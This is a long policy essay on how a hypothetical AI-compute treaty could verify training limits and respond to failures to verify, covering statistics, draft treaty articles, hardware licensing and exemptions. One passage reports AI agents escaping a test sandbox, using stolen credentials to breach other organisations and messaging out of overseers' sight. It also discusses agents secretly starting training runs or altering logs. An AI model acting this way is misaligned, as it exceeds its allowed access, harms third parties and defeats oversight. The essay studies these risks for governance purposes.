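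The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common violations are. Take 1,000 tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and suppose that 2 per cent of the tested parties are violating the limit and the test detects 90 per cent of them:

| | Number tested | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 20 | 18 |
| Complying | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are real. The test wrongly flags only one in twenty compliant parties, but there are so many of them that they produce most of the alarms. If 20 per cent of parties were violating, about 82 per cent of alarms would be real. Nobody knows the true share of violators for a treaty that doesn't exist, so inspectors couldn't work out from the test's error rates alone how likely an alarm was to be real.

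These figures are a reason to treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. Suppose compliant parties can explain nine out of ten false alarms, while inspectors wrongly clear a fifth of the violators they detected. About 5 false alarms and 14 real ones remain, so roughly three-quarters of the unexplained cases are real. That is a much better basis for a formal finding, but inspectors have cleared four of the 18 violators they had caught. The calculation also assumes that honest parties have the evidence to explain themselves, evidence that Iraq lacked.

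### When mistaken punishment weakens deterrence

Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control leaves out false alarms, but *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a short draft posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, includes them. The forum's automated filter rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed it. However, its algebra is simple enough to check, and it is correct.

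A developer in the model can follow the rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside the agreement. F is the loss from a sanction. A cheater suffers it with probability p_cheat, and a compliant developer suffers it by mistake with probability p_honest. Cheating brings an additional gain G and saves C, the expense of following the rules, but hiding it costs H. Following the rules is the better choice when

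(p_cheat − p_honest) × F > G + C − H

The left side is the deterrent. It depends on how much cheating raises a developer's chance of punishment, because even a compliant developer risks being punished by mistake. If cheating did not change that chance, even an enormous fine would not deter it.

A second condition is that developers must be willing to join. If membership is worth V to a developer and staying outside is worth nothing, it joins and complies only when V − C is greater than p_honest × F. A bigger fine discourages cheating, but it also costs honest developers more when they are fined by mistake, and so may keep them from joining.

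Suppose G is $450 million, C is $100 million and H is $50 million, so cheating is worth $500 million before any sanction. Membership is worth $300 million, or $200 million after the expense of complying. Inspectors catch and punish 60 per cent of cheaters:

| Chance of punishing a compliant party | Deterrent with a $1 billion fine | Fine needed to deter cheating | Fine at which compliant parties stay out |
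|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $550 million | $909 million | $4 billion |
| 20% | $400 million | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |

In the first row, a fine of $1 billion deters cheating without driving out compliant developers. In the second, inspectors catch just as many cheaters, but the same fine no longer deters them because complying saves them too little. Raising it to $1.25 billion would restore deterrence but drive compliant developers out, so no fine would achieve both aims. The drafters would have to reduce the mistakes, improve detection or make membership more valuable.

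Lowering the alarm threshold can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier case, where a violation adds three standard deviations to the gap, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations flags 93 per cent of violators and 7 per cent of compliant parties, a difference of about 87 percentage points. A threshold of 0.5 flags over 99 per cent of violators but also 31 per cent of compliant parties, and the difference falls to 69 points. For the annual plutonium balance at Rokkasho, one significant quantity (8 kg) is a tenth of a standard deviation. No threshold there achieves a difference of more than about 4 points, so a penalty based on that balance alone would hardly deter anyone from taking that amount.

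The draft assumes that a developer makes a single decision and cares only about expected gains and losses. Real developers also care about their reputation, and some would obey the law even when they could gain by cheating. The model also assumes that a mistaken sanction is as harmful as a deserved one. If an alarm led only to a request for more records, p_honest × F would be small even with many false alarms. The calculation therefore applies to sanctions that follow an alarm automatically, and drafters are most likely to overlook it in those cases.

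### What the drafters have to decide

The threshold for failure should start from the chip time a forbidden run needs, which is about 694,000 chip-hours under the hypothetical limit. A cautious drafter would set it lower, because a cheater might use a faster number format than the declared work and need less chip time. Halving it would give roughly 350,000 chip-hours. The hypothetical cluster takes about three days to accumulate that much chip time, but a million chips take only 21 minutes, so a fixed threshold would constantly flag every large owner. A threshold set as a percentage of each owner's chip time would avoid this, but it would let the largest owners hide the most computing.

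Using both figures for different purposes seems better. Inspectors would be entitled to ask about any gap big enough for a training run, but would report a failure only if the gap also exceeded what honest error could explain. Drafters would have to set the permitted error in advance, as the IAEA does with its international standards. Otherwise a developer could get a larger allowance by keeping worse records.

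The accounting period should be short enough for inspectors to act on what they find. The IAEA bases its periods on how long a state needs to make bomb parts, and the equivalent for the invented cluster is under six days. Dean and Larsen's two-week period is too long to meet that standard, although inspectors would still learn of the run much sooner than if they waited until May to ask about March. Shorter periods mean more tests, and therefore more false alarms. They also make slow cheating easier, so inspectors would need a running total as well, to stop a developer from building up a forbidden run over a few months through a small gap in every period.

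Drafters also have to decide which gaps to add together. If inspectors judge each cluster separately, a developer can keep every gap just below the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) examines how cloud providers could detect customers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. But if inspectors add up every unexplained hour in a company, they will count idle minutes on unconnected machines as if they were one training run. A reasonable compromise would be to add up all the gaps among chips with fast connections to each other, and to add gaps across sites only when there is some sign of a link, such as matching times or large data transfers.

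Finally, the agreement should say how long a developer has to explain a gap. Paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards agreements sets no deadline. A developer can find a duplicate log in a day, but may need weeks to obtain records from a customer or a power company. Thirty days might be fair, but the hypothetical cluster can perform five more runs at the limit in that time. Drafters who allow that long therefore need inspectors to watch the cluster closely, so that the gap doesn't grow while the developer is explaining it.

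## What should follow a failure to verify, and who should decide?

If a developer hasn't explained a gap by the deadline, somebody has to choose a response. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the most detailed text so far, lets inspectors refuse a training run or switch off chips when they can't confirm compliance, but reserves sanctions for established violations. This broadly follows the sensible principle that weaker evidence should lead to more reversible measures. The draft departs from that principle for the most severe measure, since it allows a single state to attack a data centre on "credible evidence". Switching off chips is also less reversible than it looks if a company has paying customers.

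### What sets off each measure in the draft treaty

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the invented case. A technical body runs the monitoring, and an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, takes the political decisions. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues give almost every measure its own trigger:

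| Measure | What sets it off | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (Article IV) | Inspectors lack sufficient access to the data | Technical body |
| Halting chip production at a factory (Article VI) | Tracking and monitoring are not feasible or not in place | The text requires the halt, and the technical body allows the restart |
| Switching off chips (Article VII) | Available methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" about their use | Technical body |
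| Challenge inspection (Article X) | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Council, by consensus |
| Sanctions or loss of hardware (Article XI) | The council determines that there was a violation | Council, by consensus |
| Sabotage, seizure or military action (Article XII) | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence | Any member state, with a later review by the council |

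Refusing a run is the mildest of these measures, because the developer has not started training and loses only time. It can open its data and apply again. Halting a factory does more damage. Most AI chips come from versions of one manufacturing process at the Taiwanese company TSMC, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run it. Halting one of those plants because inspectors couldn't monitor it might stop a large part of the world's supply of new chips, although everyone who already had chips could keep using them.

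The rule on switching off chips is the closest equivalent to paragraph 19 in the nuclear agreements, but it is stricter. Under paragraph 19 the IAEA's Board "may" act, whereas under Article VII the hardware "must be powered off", and inspectors then keep checking that it stays off. The draft does not define sufficient assurance. Because it refers to "current verification methods" rather than to the owner's conduct, a cluster could be shut down only because no good enough test exists. Scher and colleagues accept this in their notes, writing that until remote monitoring is secure, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off.

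Article VII also allows milder restrictions on the chips, such as limiting the bandwidth between them. If such a limit makes large training runs impractical and inspectors can check that it is in place, they may have sufficient assurance, in which case the duty to switch off the chips does not arise. Drafters could make this order explicit by requiring inspectors to try restrictions first.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a second version of the text, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence. The draft has the same rule on switching off chips, but its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. If the agency does not answer a request for a training run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the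 agency can extend the period as often as it likes and a state can appeal against excessive delay. The version by Scher and colleagues instead requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing before it starts.

Only the version by Scher and colleagues mentions remote deactivation, which would allow the council to disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". Because the council needs consensus, the United States would have to agree before anyone disabled American chips. It would also have to agree to any sanctions against itself, since the text makes no exception for a council member accused of a violation. Each of the two leading AI powers could also veto an order by the technical body to switch off its own chips, but a third country could not. Under the majority rule in the other version, no single government could block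 a decision.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

A small calculation shows why weak evidence can justify a short halt but not a confiscation. Let p be the probability that a forbidden run is under way on a cluster, D the damage that stopping it would avert, and C the cost of the measure to a compliant developer. If the measure would certainly stop the run, its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to an innocent party when pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

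p > C / (C + D)

Suppose D is $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, halting the hypothetical cluster for three days wastes $720,000 of chip time, so the halt is worthwhile if p is above 0.7 per cent. A 30-day halt wastes $7.2 million and is worthwhile if p is above 6.7 per cent. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 5,000 chips are worth about $156 million. Confiscating them is worthwhile if p is above 61 per cent.

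These thresholds depend heavily on D. If D is $100 billion, confiscation would be worthwhile with p as low as 0.16 per cent. Anyone who thinks a forbidden run could lead to human extinction would set D far higher, and the formula would then justify almost any measure, even with almost no evidence.

The comparison between measures holds however large D is. If a three-day halt stops the run as surely as confiscation does, confiscating the chips costs about $155 million more and averts no further damage. Inspectors should therefore start with the cheapest measure that would stop the run and use the time to improve the evidence. A harsher measure is justified when the milder one fails, for example because the owner refuses to switch anything off.

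The draft's Article XII only partly follows this logic. It describes cyberattacks, seizures and military action as a last resort, normally after steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The state that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. But it may skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and it decides for itself whether there is one. It can launch an irreversible airstrike without the consent of the United States or China, even though both must agree to sanctions, which can be lifted later. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and if either of those two countries carried it out, that country could block any finding against itself.

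Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states would act in self-defence anyway, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit misuse. They hope states will wait for a ruling because the treaty's deadlines are short. Although no text can stop a government that feels threatened, this article makes an attack less risky for the attacker by obliging the other members not to retaliate. A better rule would withhold that protection unless the attacker had first requested an inspection or a halt and been refused.

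Missing logs alone would not meet the standard of Article XII, but they could eventually lead a government to invoke it. Suppose inspectors cannot verify a cluster in a country without a seat on the council, and the technical body orders it switched off. If the country refuses, it has broken Article VII. A hostile government could then present the refusal as credible evidence of a secret project, although the country might only be protecting an intelligence service in the same building.

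### Is switching off chips reversible?

If chips are switched off after a failure to verify, a training run can later continue from its last saved copy, so the developer loses time and rent but little of its work. A company that sells access to its models risks losing customers. They may forgive an hour's outage, but in a month many of them will have moved to a competitor, and switching the chips back on won't bring them back. Some customers may also have built the service into work that cannot wait, such as handling emergency calls.

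If the hypothetical cluster really was serving customers during the days the developer could not document, switching it off would disrupt a legitimate business. A large company might move those customers to another data centre, but a company with only one cluster might not survive.

Switching off chips can also destroy evidence, because their working memory loses its contents without power. Inspectors should copy or fingerprint those contents before cutting the power.

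Stopping the training while continuing to serve customers would do less harm. AI Futures Project suggests this for a temporary national pause, in which companies would have to devote all their computing power to outside customers or leave it idle. Inspectors could do the same at a single suspicious cluster by slowing the connections between groups of its chips. Most customers would probably notice little, as long as the model they use fits within one group.

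This kind of hold is harder to verify than a full shutdown, and it prevents less activity. AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Still, the hold is a better first response than a shutdown when the doubt concerns training. Inspectors would switch off the chips only if the owner refused the restriction or if they could not confirm that it worked.

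### A ladder of responses

No published proposal sets out a full sequence of responses with a decider and an appeal at every step. The sequence below is one option. It borrows several deadlines from the draft treaty and the idea of a blocking vote from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to explain | A gap big enough for a forbidden run | Inspectors | Reply within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | None |
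| Formal deadline | No explanation, or an incomplete one | Head of the inspectorate | 30 days in total | One extension for records that others hold |
| Closer inspection | A gap that is still open, or a refusal to answer | Head of the inspectorate, unless three-quarters of the council object | Access within 24 hours | Only over what inspectors may see |
| Hold on the affected chips | A gap larger than honest error can explain | Head of the inspectorate | 14 days, then the council must renew it | Independent panel, within 3 days |
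| Wider pause | Signs of a link to other sites, or defiance of a hold | Council majority, without the party concerned | 30 days, renewable by a new vote | Independent panel, within 10 days |
| Penalties | An established violation or deliberate obstruction | Council, after the panel has confirmed the facts | Fixed in advance | Arbitration before the penalty takes effect |

The steps need not happen in order. If inspectors see signs of a training run in progress, they should be able to impose a hold on the first day and ask for an explanation afterwards.

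In the invented case, inspectors might send their request on 4 May and hear about the failed storage server on 5 May. Suppose the developer then produces billing records, and its customers' logs confirm them for seven of the nine days. The other two days amount to 240,000 chip-hours, which is below even the cautious threshold of 350,000 for a run at the limit, so inspectors can close the case without a hold. If the records cover only two days, 840,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for and the inspectors go on to the next step.

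A hold should stay in force during an appeal, because a developer that is cheating could otherwise finish its training run before the appeal is decided. A financial penalty can wait, because it can still be collected three months later. If the panel finds that inspectors had no good reason for a hold, the treaty's budget could pay the developer for the lost chip time. That would be about $3.4 million for 14 days on the invented cluster, enough to make a director consider a hold carefully without making inspectors afraid to act.

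Drafters also have to decide how a hold ends when, as in Iraq, the missing evidence no longer exists. They could let the developer either explain the gap or accept stricter monitoring, such as duplicate logs held by inspectors, together with interviews and a search for undeclared models. The second option would allow a developer that really lost its logs to reopen.

A developer that deleted its logs on purpose could do the same, which is the main weakness of a ladder built on reversible steps. In the earlier example of a $1 billion fine, a violator that kept its records could expect to lose $600 million, while one that deleted them would lose $3.4 million to a hold. Stricter monitoring and the search for hidden models would reduce the advantage of deleting logs, and a second unexplained gap could lead straight to a wider pause. Some of the advantage would remain unless drafters were willing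 to punish honest developers for accidents.

The ladder leaves much to the judgment of the inspectorate, which would need people who can tell a real server failure from a staged one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and estimate that senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that paid typical international-agency salaries would probably lose many of its best people to the companies they inspect.

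### If nobody takes a decision

If the people who would decide how to respond are absent, divided or afraid, the response still happens by default under an automatic rule, but not under a discretionary one.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors, who published their proposal through Uppsala University in June 2026, propose triggering inspections automatically. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data companies volunteer. An anomaly in computing use would then trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. They argue that verification can't depend on accusations because states tend not to request a challenge inspection when a violator has a powerful patron.

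Andersson Sundén and colleagues use a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In multilateral treaties, inspectors came from an institution in 47 per cent of cases. They think that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The figures describe how states designed past treaties and cannot show which design worked better.

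The proposal leaves open how sensitive the automatic triggers should be. If each large site produced one false alarm every three years, as in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a country with 300 sites would have about 100 a year. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a cheater could wait until false alarms had used up the quota. It would be more practical to request an explanation for each anomaly and inspect only the sites whose operators could not give one. Governments would also control much of the data, such as electricity records, so a violating government might be able to prevent an alarm.

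Voting rules also determine whether an inspection goes ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council blocks it. In the If Anyone Builds It version of the draft treaty, it goes ahead if eight of the 15 members vote for it. In the version by Scher and colleagues, both the United States and China must approve it, so either can keep inspectors out of a suspected site on its own territory. This version partly makes up for that by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and letting each run its own verification effort, but neither can use that information to force an inspection the other refuses.

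### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Engineers could build an automatic response into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its owner obtains a new licence. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster had been doing, the regulator would not renew the licences for its chips.

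*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares such controls to a tax that employers withhold from wages. Seizing chips or fining a data centre after a violation is more like collecting unpaid tax later. The comparison fits well because, under withholding, the state already has its money when a dispute over the amount begins. A regulator that issues licences is in a similarly strong position when a developer has to explain its records.

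To stop the hypothetical cluster from finishing a forbidden run on one set of licences, the regulator would have to make them run out after less than 5.8 days of full use. For an owner of a million chips working together at the same speed, the limit would be about 42 minutes. Because licences count operations regardless of purpose, answering customers' questions would use them up as fast as training would. Large owners would therefore need either very frequent renewals or a separate rule for chips shown to be serving customers.

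*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes delivering licensing through an update to firmware, the basic software built into a chip. According to the paper, existing chips could potentially support this within a year if they had certain common security features. Attackers might get around it, but perhaps only with expensive equipment and not reliably on thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refuse to install the update, and that today's chips probably wouldn't withstand attacks by a determined state.

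Stronger versions would take longer to deploy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker could not disable the mechanism by attacking a single point. Manufacturers need years to design such chips, and owners would need longer still to replace the old ones. Each renewal would also require the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data. This may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, because someone could hide secrets even in that small amount.

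The off-switch design could require several independent bodies to approve each renewal of a chip's licence. If the United States and China must both approve renewals, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing, whereas each could protect its own chips if both had to agree to a shutdown. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran reversed the veto in the same way, letting a permanent member of the Security Council use it to restore sanctions rather than block them. With licences, a government could respond to a quarrel about tariffs by shutting down chips that its rival's hospitals and banks rely on, and a technical fault at the licensing office might do the same by accident.

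Scher and colleagues mention joint licensing as a way to deter countries from leaving the treaty, but their draft does not include it. They also mention switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. These are a poor response to a failure to verify, because the clusters would stay disabled even if the failure were later explained. A licence that reduces the chips' capacity when it expires is much better, particularly if the chips can still serve customers.

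Automatic action best suits responses that do little harm to an innocent party, such as a request for records or a visit. A wider pause should need a vote, because judging its effects on millions of users cannot be reduced to a formula. A hold falls in between, and a time limit can combine automatic action with a vote. The draft treaty already does this for emergency changes to its thresholds. The Director-General can make them at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. An inspectorate could impose a hold just as quickly, and the hold would lapse if the council could not agree to approve it.

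### Domestic rules

A national government could act on doubts about compliance without most of these diplomatic problems. It can compel companies to open their records, and they can appeal to a court. In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to slow its own developers, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing AI development.

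The first is the temporary pause that leaves paid inference running. The second sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and places auditors inside the companies to check them. The third would stop companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage that research.

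The fourth, which AI Futures Project considers best in principle, would put the burden of proof on the developer. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk a company's work would pose over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. One example limit is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Three companies at that level for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that AI Futures Project considers achievable if other countries do not slow down. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

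A risk ceiling could stop training after a failure to verify without a separate rule about missing evidence, because assessors who couldn't see what a cluster was doing would presumably raise their risk estimate. The choice of assessors would matter a great deal. Suppose the ceiling were 1 per cent a month and three equally weighted assessors estimated the risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 2.4 per cent. The average would be 1.1 per cent, so the highest estimate would stop a company that the other two assessors would have cleared.

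AI Futures Project recognises that risk estimates could be biased. Because they depend on judgement, a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove it. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. A limit on computing shares applies to every company alike, and an exception for a favourite is fairly easy to spot. These are good reasons to start with cruder rules like this limit, as the proposal recommends, even though they slow safe and dangerous work equally.

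OpenAI took a position close to the fourth option in September 2026, when it said that developers should have to make safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error on tasks scored by a person or a program. Under such a rule, training would stop unless the developer had made a safety case, so nobody would have to prove that the run was dangerous.

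The rule would apply at a point when pausing is convenient, because a developer can save the model, wait for a decision and resume, while customers keep using earlier models. But a safety case has to support a much harder claim than chip accounts do. Inspectors can add up chip-hours, whereas experts disagree about what would show that a more capable model is safe. The rule would also need an outside judge, because a company that approved its own safety cases could keep training whenever it found its argument convincing.

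## Where would developers be unable to show absence?

Even a developer that complied with a training limit would fail some of the checks the limit might require. It can't produce logs that nobody kept, or find out what other people have done with a model it published, so a treaty shouldn't require either. Reinforcement learning and customers' private workloads are hard to check mainly because the tools don't exist or providers don't offer them. Universities and small firms would have trouble mainly because they lack money and staff. Drafters can exempt or work around many of these cases, but most exemptions leave some computing unchecked. In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed avoiding most of these checks by replacing today's AI chips with chips that are impractical for training.

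| Case | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No tested way to trace generated text into training | Unworkable today |
| Many small experiments | Missing records of which model grew out of which | Only costly |
| What staff learned from those experiments | Logic | Unworkable in principle |
| Customers' private workloads | Confidentiality and deleted data | Mostly unworkable today |
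| Computing from before logging began | Missing records | Unworkable in principle |
| Classified work | Confidentiality | Workable only for small, separate clusters |
| Published models that others modify | Logic, since the publisher can't see the copies | Unworkable in principle |
| Jobs started by AI agents | No reliable way to notice them all | Unworkable today |
| Universities and small firms | Staff and money | Only costly |

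### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task before the model's parameters are updated. Generating those attempts is ordinary inference, and the developer can do it on separate chips in another building. If the developer declares that those chips are serving customers, it has to show that none of the text they produced went into training.

Generation can take most of the computing. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes six. A developer that generates ten tokens for every one it trains on spends 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77 per cent, on generation. If a treaty counted only the computing used to change parameters, a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as about 9 × 10²³ and fall below the hypothetical limit of 10²⁴.

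A treaty should therefore count the generated text too, but nobody can tell from the text alone what it is for. A developer could save its model's answers to customers and train on them a year later. Inspectors would have to trace the data back from the training job, which they can do only if they have found the job.

Today's tools can't even verify that inference chips aren't changing parameters. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets out what such checks would require for its author to be confident that they would substantially slow training. Inspectors would have to either account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-compute their outputs so that less than 0.01 per cent could carry hidden data.

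Wiping the memory would erase a half-trained model, and re-computing the outputs would keep chips from secretly exchanging their changes to the model. If a cluster sends out 2 megabytes of text a second, 0.01 per cent of that is 200 bytes a second. At that rate, one full exchange of changes to the 40-billion-parameter model would take more than twelve years. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds. Chips that met all three could still be generating attempts for reinforcement learning, because generating them is inference.

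### Experiments that add up

The hypothetical cluster could complete 5,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP in a month. Each would use a thousandth of the computing allowed for one run, but together they would use five times that limit. Experiments that continue training each other's models amount to a single run split into parts. Developers can also average the parameters of separately trained models, so one model may derive from hundreds of others.

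Keeping records of this is affordable. If every experiment saved an 80-gigabyte model, a month's models would fill 400 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte, storing them would cost $10,000 a month, compared with $7.4 million for the cluster's chip time. Getting researchers to label thousands of experiments properly would take more work, but the software that starts the jobs can record most of this information automatically.

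Experiments may also contribute only knowledge to a permitted training run. If researchers discover a method that halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, the developer can get as much from a permitted run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP as it used to get from 1.8 × 10²⁴. Since experiments are run to learn something, the developer can't show that it learned nothing from them.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing training on monitored chips for new methods, and checking that models on those chips aren't doing restricted research. It acknowledges that these checks can't rule out progress in secret data centres. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would need to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that no model was doing restricted research. A limit in FLOP works better if it doesn't depend on what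 researchers know, and the parties can lower it if methods improve.

### Customers' private workloads

A developer that claims its chips were serving customers may have promised those customers not to keep the records that would prove it. Companies that handle sensitive data can buy access to some models on zero-data-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted, for use in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and said the order did not affect customers with zero-data-retention agreements because it had never stored their data.

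Billing records survive and show how many tokens each customer used. Inspectors could convert the tokens into chip time and ask customers to confirm the totals. But a developer that wanted to hide a training run could set up a company to buy tokens that were never generated and confirm the purchase.

Cankaya and colleagues' device would send inspectors hashes, but these don't solve the problem either, because inspectors can't check a hash months later without the original data, which the provider has deleted. They would have to sample the work before deletion. A sealed computer in the data centre could immediately repeat a few randomly chosen requests, report only whether the answers matched, and then erase the data.

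Chips could also help, since some can already keep data encrypted while processing it and sign a statement of which software they ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that cloud companies offer this to customers who rent machines, but not through the interfaces used to send prompts to a model. It calls the gap a "productisation decision" rather than a research problem, and says closing it is the cheapest single step that would improve its ratings of ways to govern inference. Signed statements would still depend on chips that can resist tampering.

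A cloud company that rents out the chips themselves often knows only who rented them and for how long. It can't explain what the customer computed, so the treaty should require the customer to do so. The cloud company would have to identify its customers and stop renting to any that refused.

### Classified work

A government that runs intelligence work on a cluster would be asked to show that none of that work was forbidden training. It may have perfect records, but it won't show them to a rival, and a contractor who showed them could be committing a crime. Domestic inspectors with security clearance could check the records, but a rival state would have little reason to believe the inspectors.

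*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks for when states don't trust the monitoring of certain chips. They could let each other see the full workloads, or power the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. An intelligence agency would be very unlikely to accept the first option, and the second would end the work the agency wants to protect.

A government could make a smaller concession by revealing that records exist but not what they contain. It could hand over hashes of its classified logs, which would make later changes detectable, but inspectors still wouldn't know whether the logs described a training run.

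### Old computing and published models

A developer may be unable to show inspectors that it broke no limit in the period before the treaty required logs. Like Iraq in the 1990s, it may have destroyed its records or never made them, and no future technology can recover them. Inspectors can no longer rely on publications instead. In 2020 OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, as Fist, Khan and colleagues recall in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but companies now share little of this information.

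If inspectors find an undeclared model in 2029, its developer may say that training finished before the treaty began. File dates are easy to change, so they can't prove whether this is true.

The publisher of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can document its own training but not what others do with their copies. Suppose the publisher used 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a stranger then trained the model for another 2 × 10²³, which would take only 64 H100s about three months. The resulting model would be over the limit.

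The publisher can't technically prevent additional training either. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another forum post, says that there is no known way to make published parameters resist modification, and that removing a model's safety training costs almost nothing compared with the original training. The duty to account for additional training therefore has to fall on whoever does it.

Drafters also have to decide how to count the compute used to train models that are already public. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 times the hypothetical limit, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in 2024. If that compute counted toward later users' totals, anyone who trained the model further, even briefly, would break the treaty.

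### Jobs that AI agents start

Developers increasingly let AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, write code and run experiments. A developer would have to show that no agent had started a forbidden training run without permission. An agent using valid credentials would leave the same traces as an authorised user, and an agent with enough access might alter the logs.

The incidents of summer 2026 involved attacks on other organisations' computers, not secret training, but they indicate how slowly a developer may notice what its agents are doing. Fortune reported that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company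 concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. That was nine days after the attack began, whereas a forbidden training run on the invented cluster takes less than six.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. It may have learned of some of the breaches before announcing them, so the time between these dates is only an upper limit on how long it took to discover them.

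The main problem at OpenAI was probably that nobody recognised in time what the records meant, rather than that records were missing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unapproved message board. Hugging Face had a reason to investigate because it was under attack, but a secret training job inside the developer's own data centre might have no outside victim to report it.

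But training occupies chips that other people want. Staff at a company with 5,000 chips would notice if an agent took all of them for six days. At a company with a million chips, the same job would use half a per cent of them.

Developers can require a person to approve any large training job and keep the logs on a system that agents can't reach. Reading the agents' reasoning is not a reliable safeguard, because, as *Beyond Training* warns, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Two bills in Congress would also improve reporting, according to Fist and colleagues, but developers still couldn't report training jobs they hadn't noticed. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally.

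A verification trigger handles this case better than a violation trigger, because inspectors can restrict the chips without first deciding whether the developer is to blame for what its agents did. An unauthorised run is at least as good a reason for a hold as an authorised one.

### Universities and small firms

A university cluster may run jobs for hundreds of students, many of whom leave without documenting their work. The university could keep better records, but doing so would take up a larger share of its budget than of a big company's. Suppose record-keeping requires one employee who costs $150,000 a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 13 per cent of the value of the chip time on a cluster of 64 H100s, but only 0.2 per cent on the hypothetical cluster of 5,000.

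The 64 chips also present little risk by themselves. At least 80 H100s are needed to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration for clusters of more than 16 H100s, and 16 would take almost five years to finish the same run.

### Exemptions and workarounds

The simplest remedy for missing old records is to apply the rules only to future computing. To stop developers from passing off new models as old, the treaty could require them to register a hash of every existing large model by a fixed date. The hash would reveal nothing about the model, and inspectors could presume that any unregistered large model they found later was new. Developers would need a chance to correct honest omissions, such as a forgotten copy on an old disk. They might also rush to train models before the deadline. With six months' notice, the hypothetical cluster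 could complete 31 training runs at the limit.

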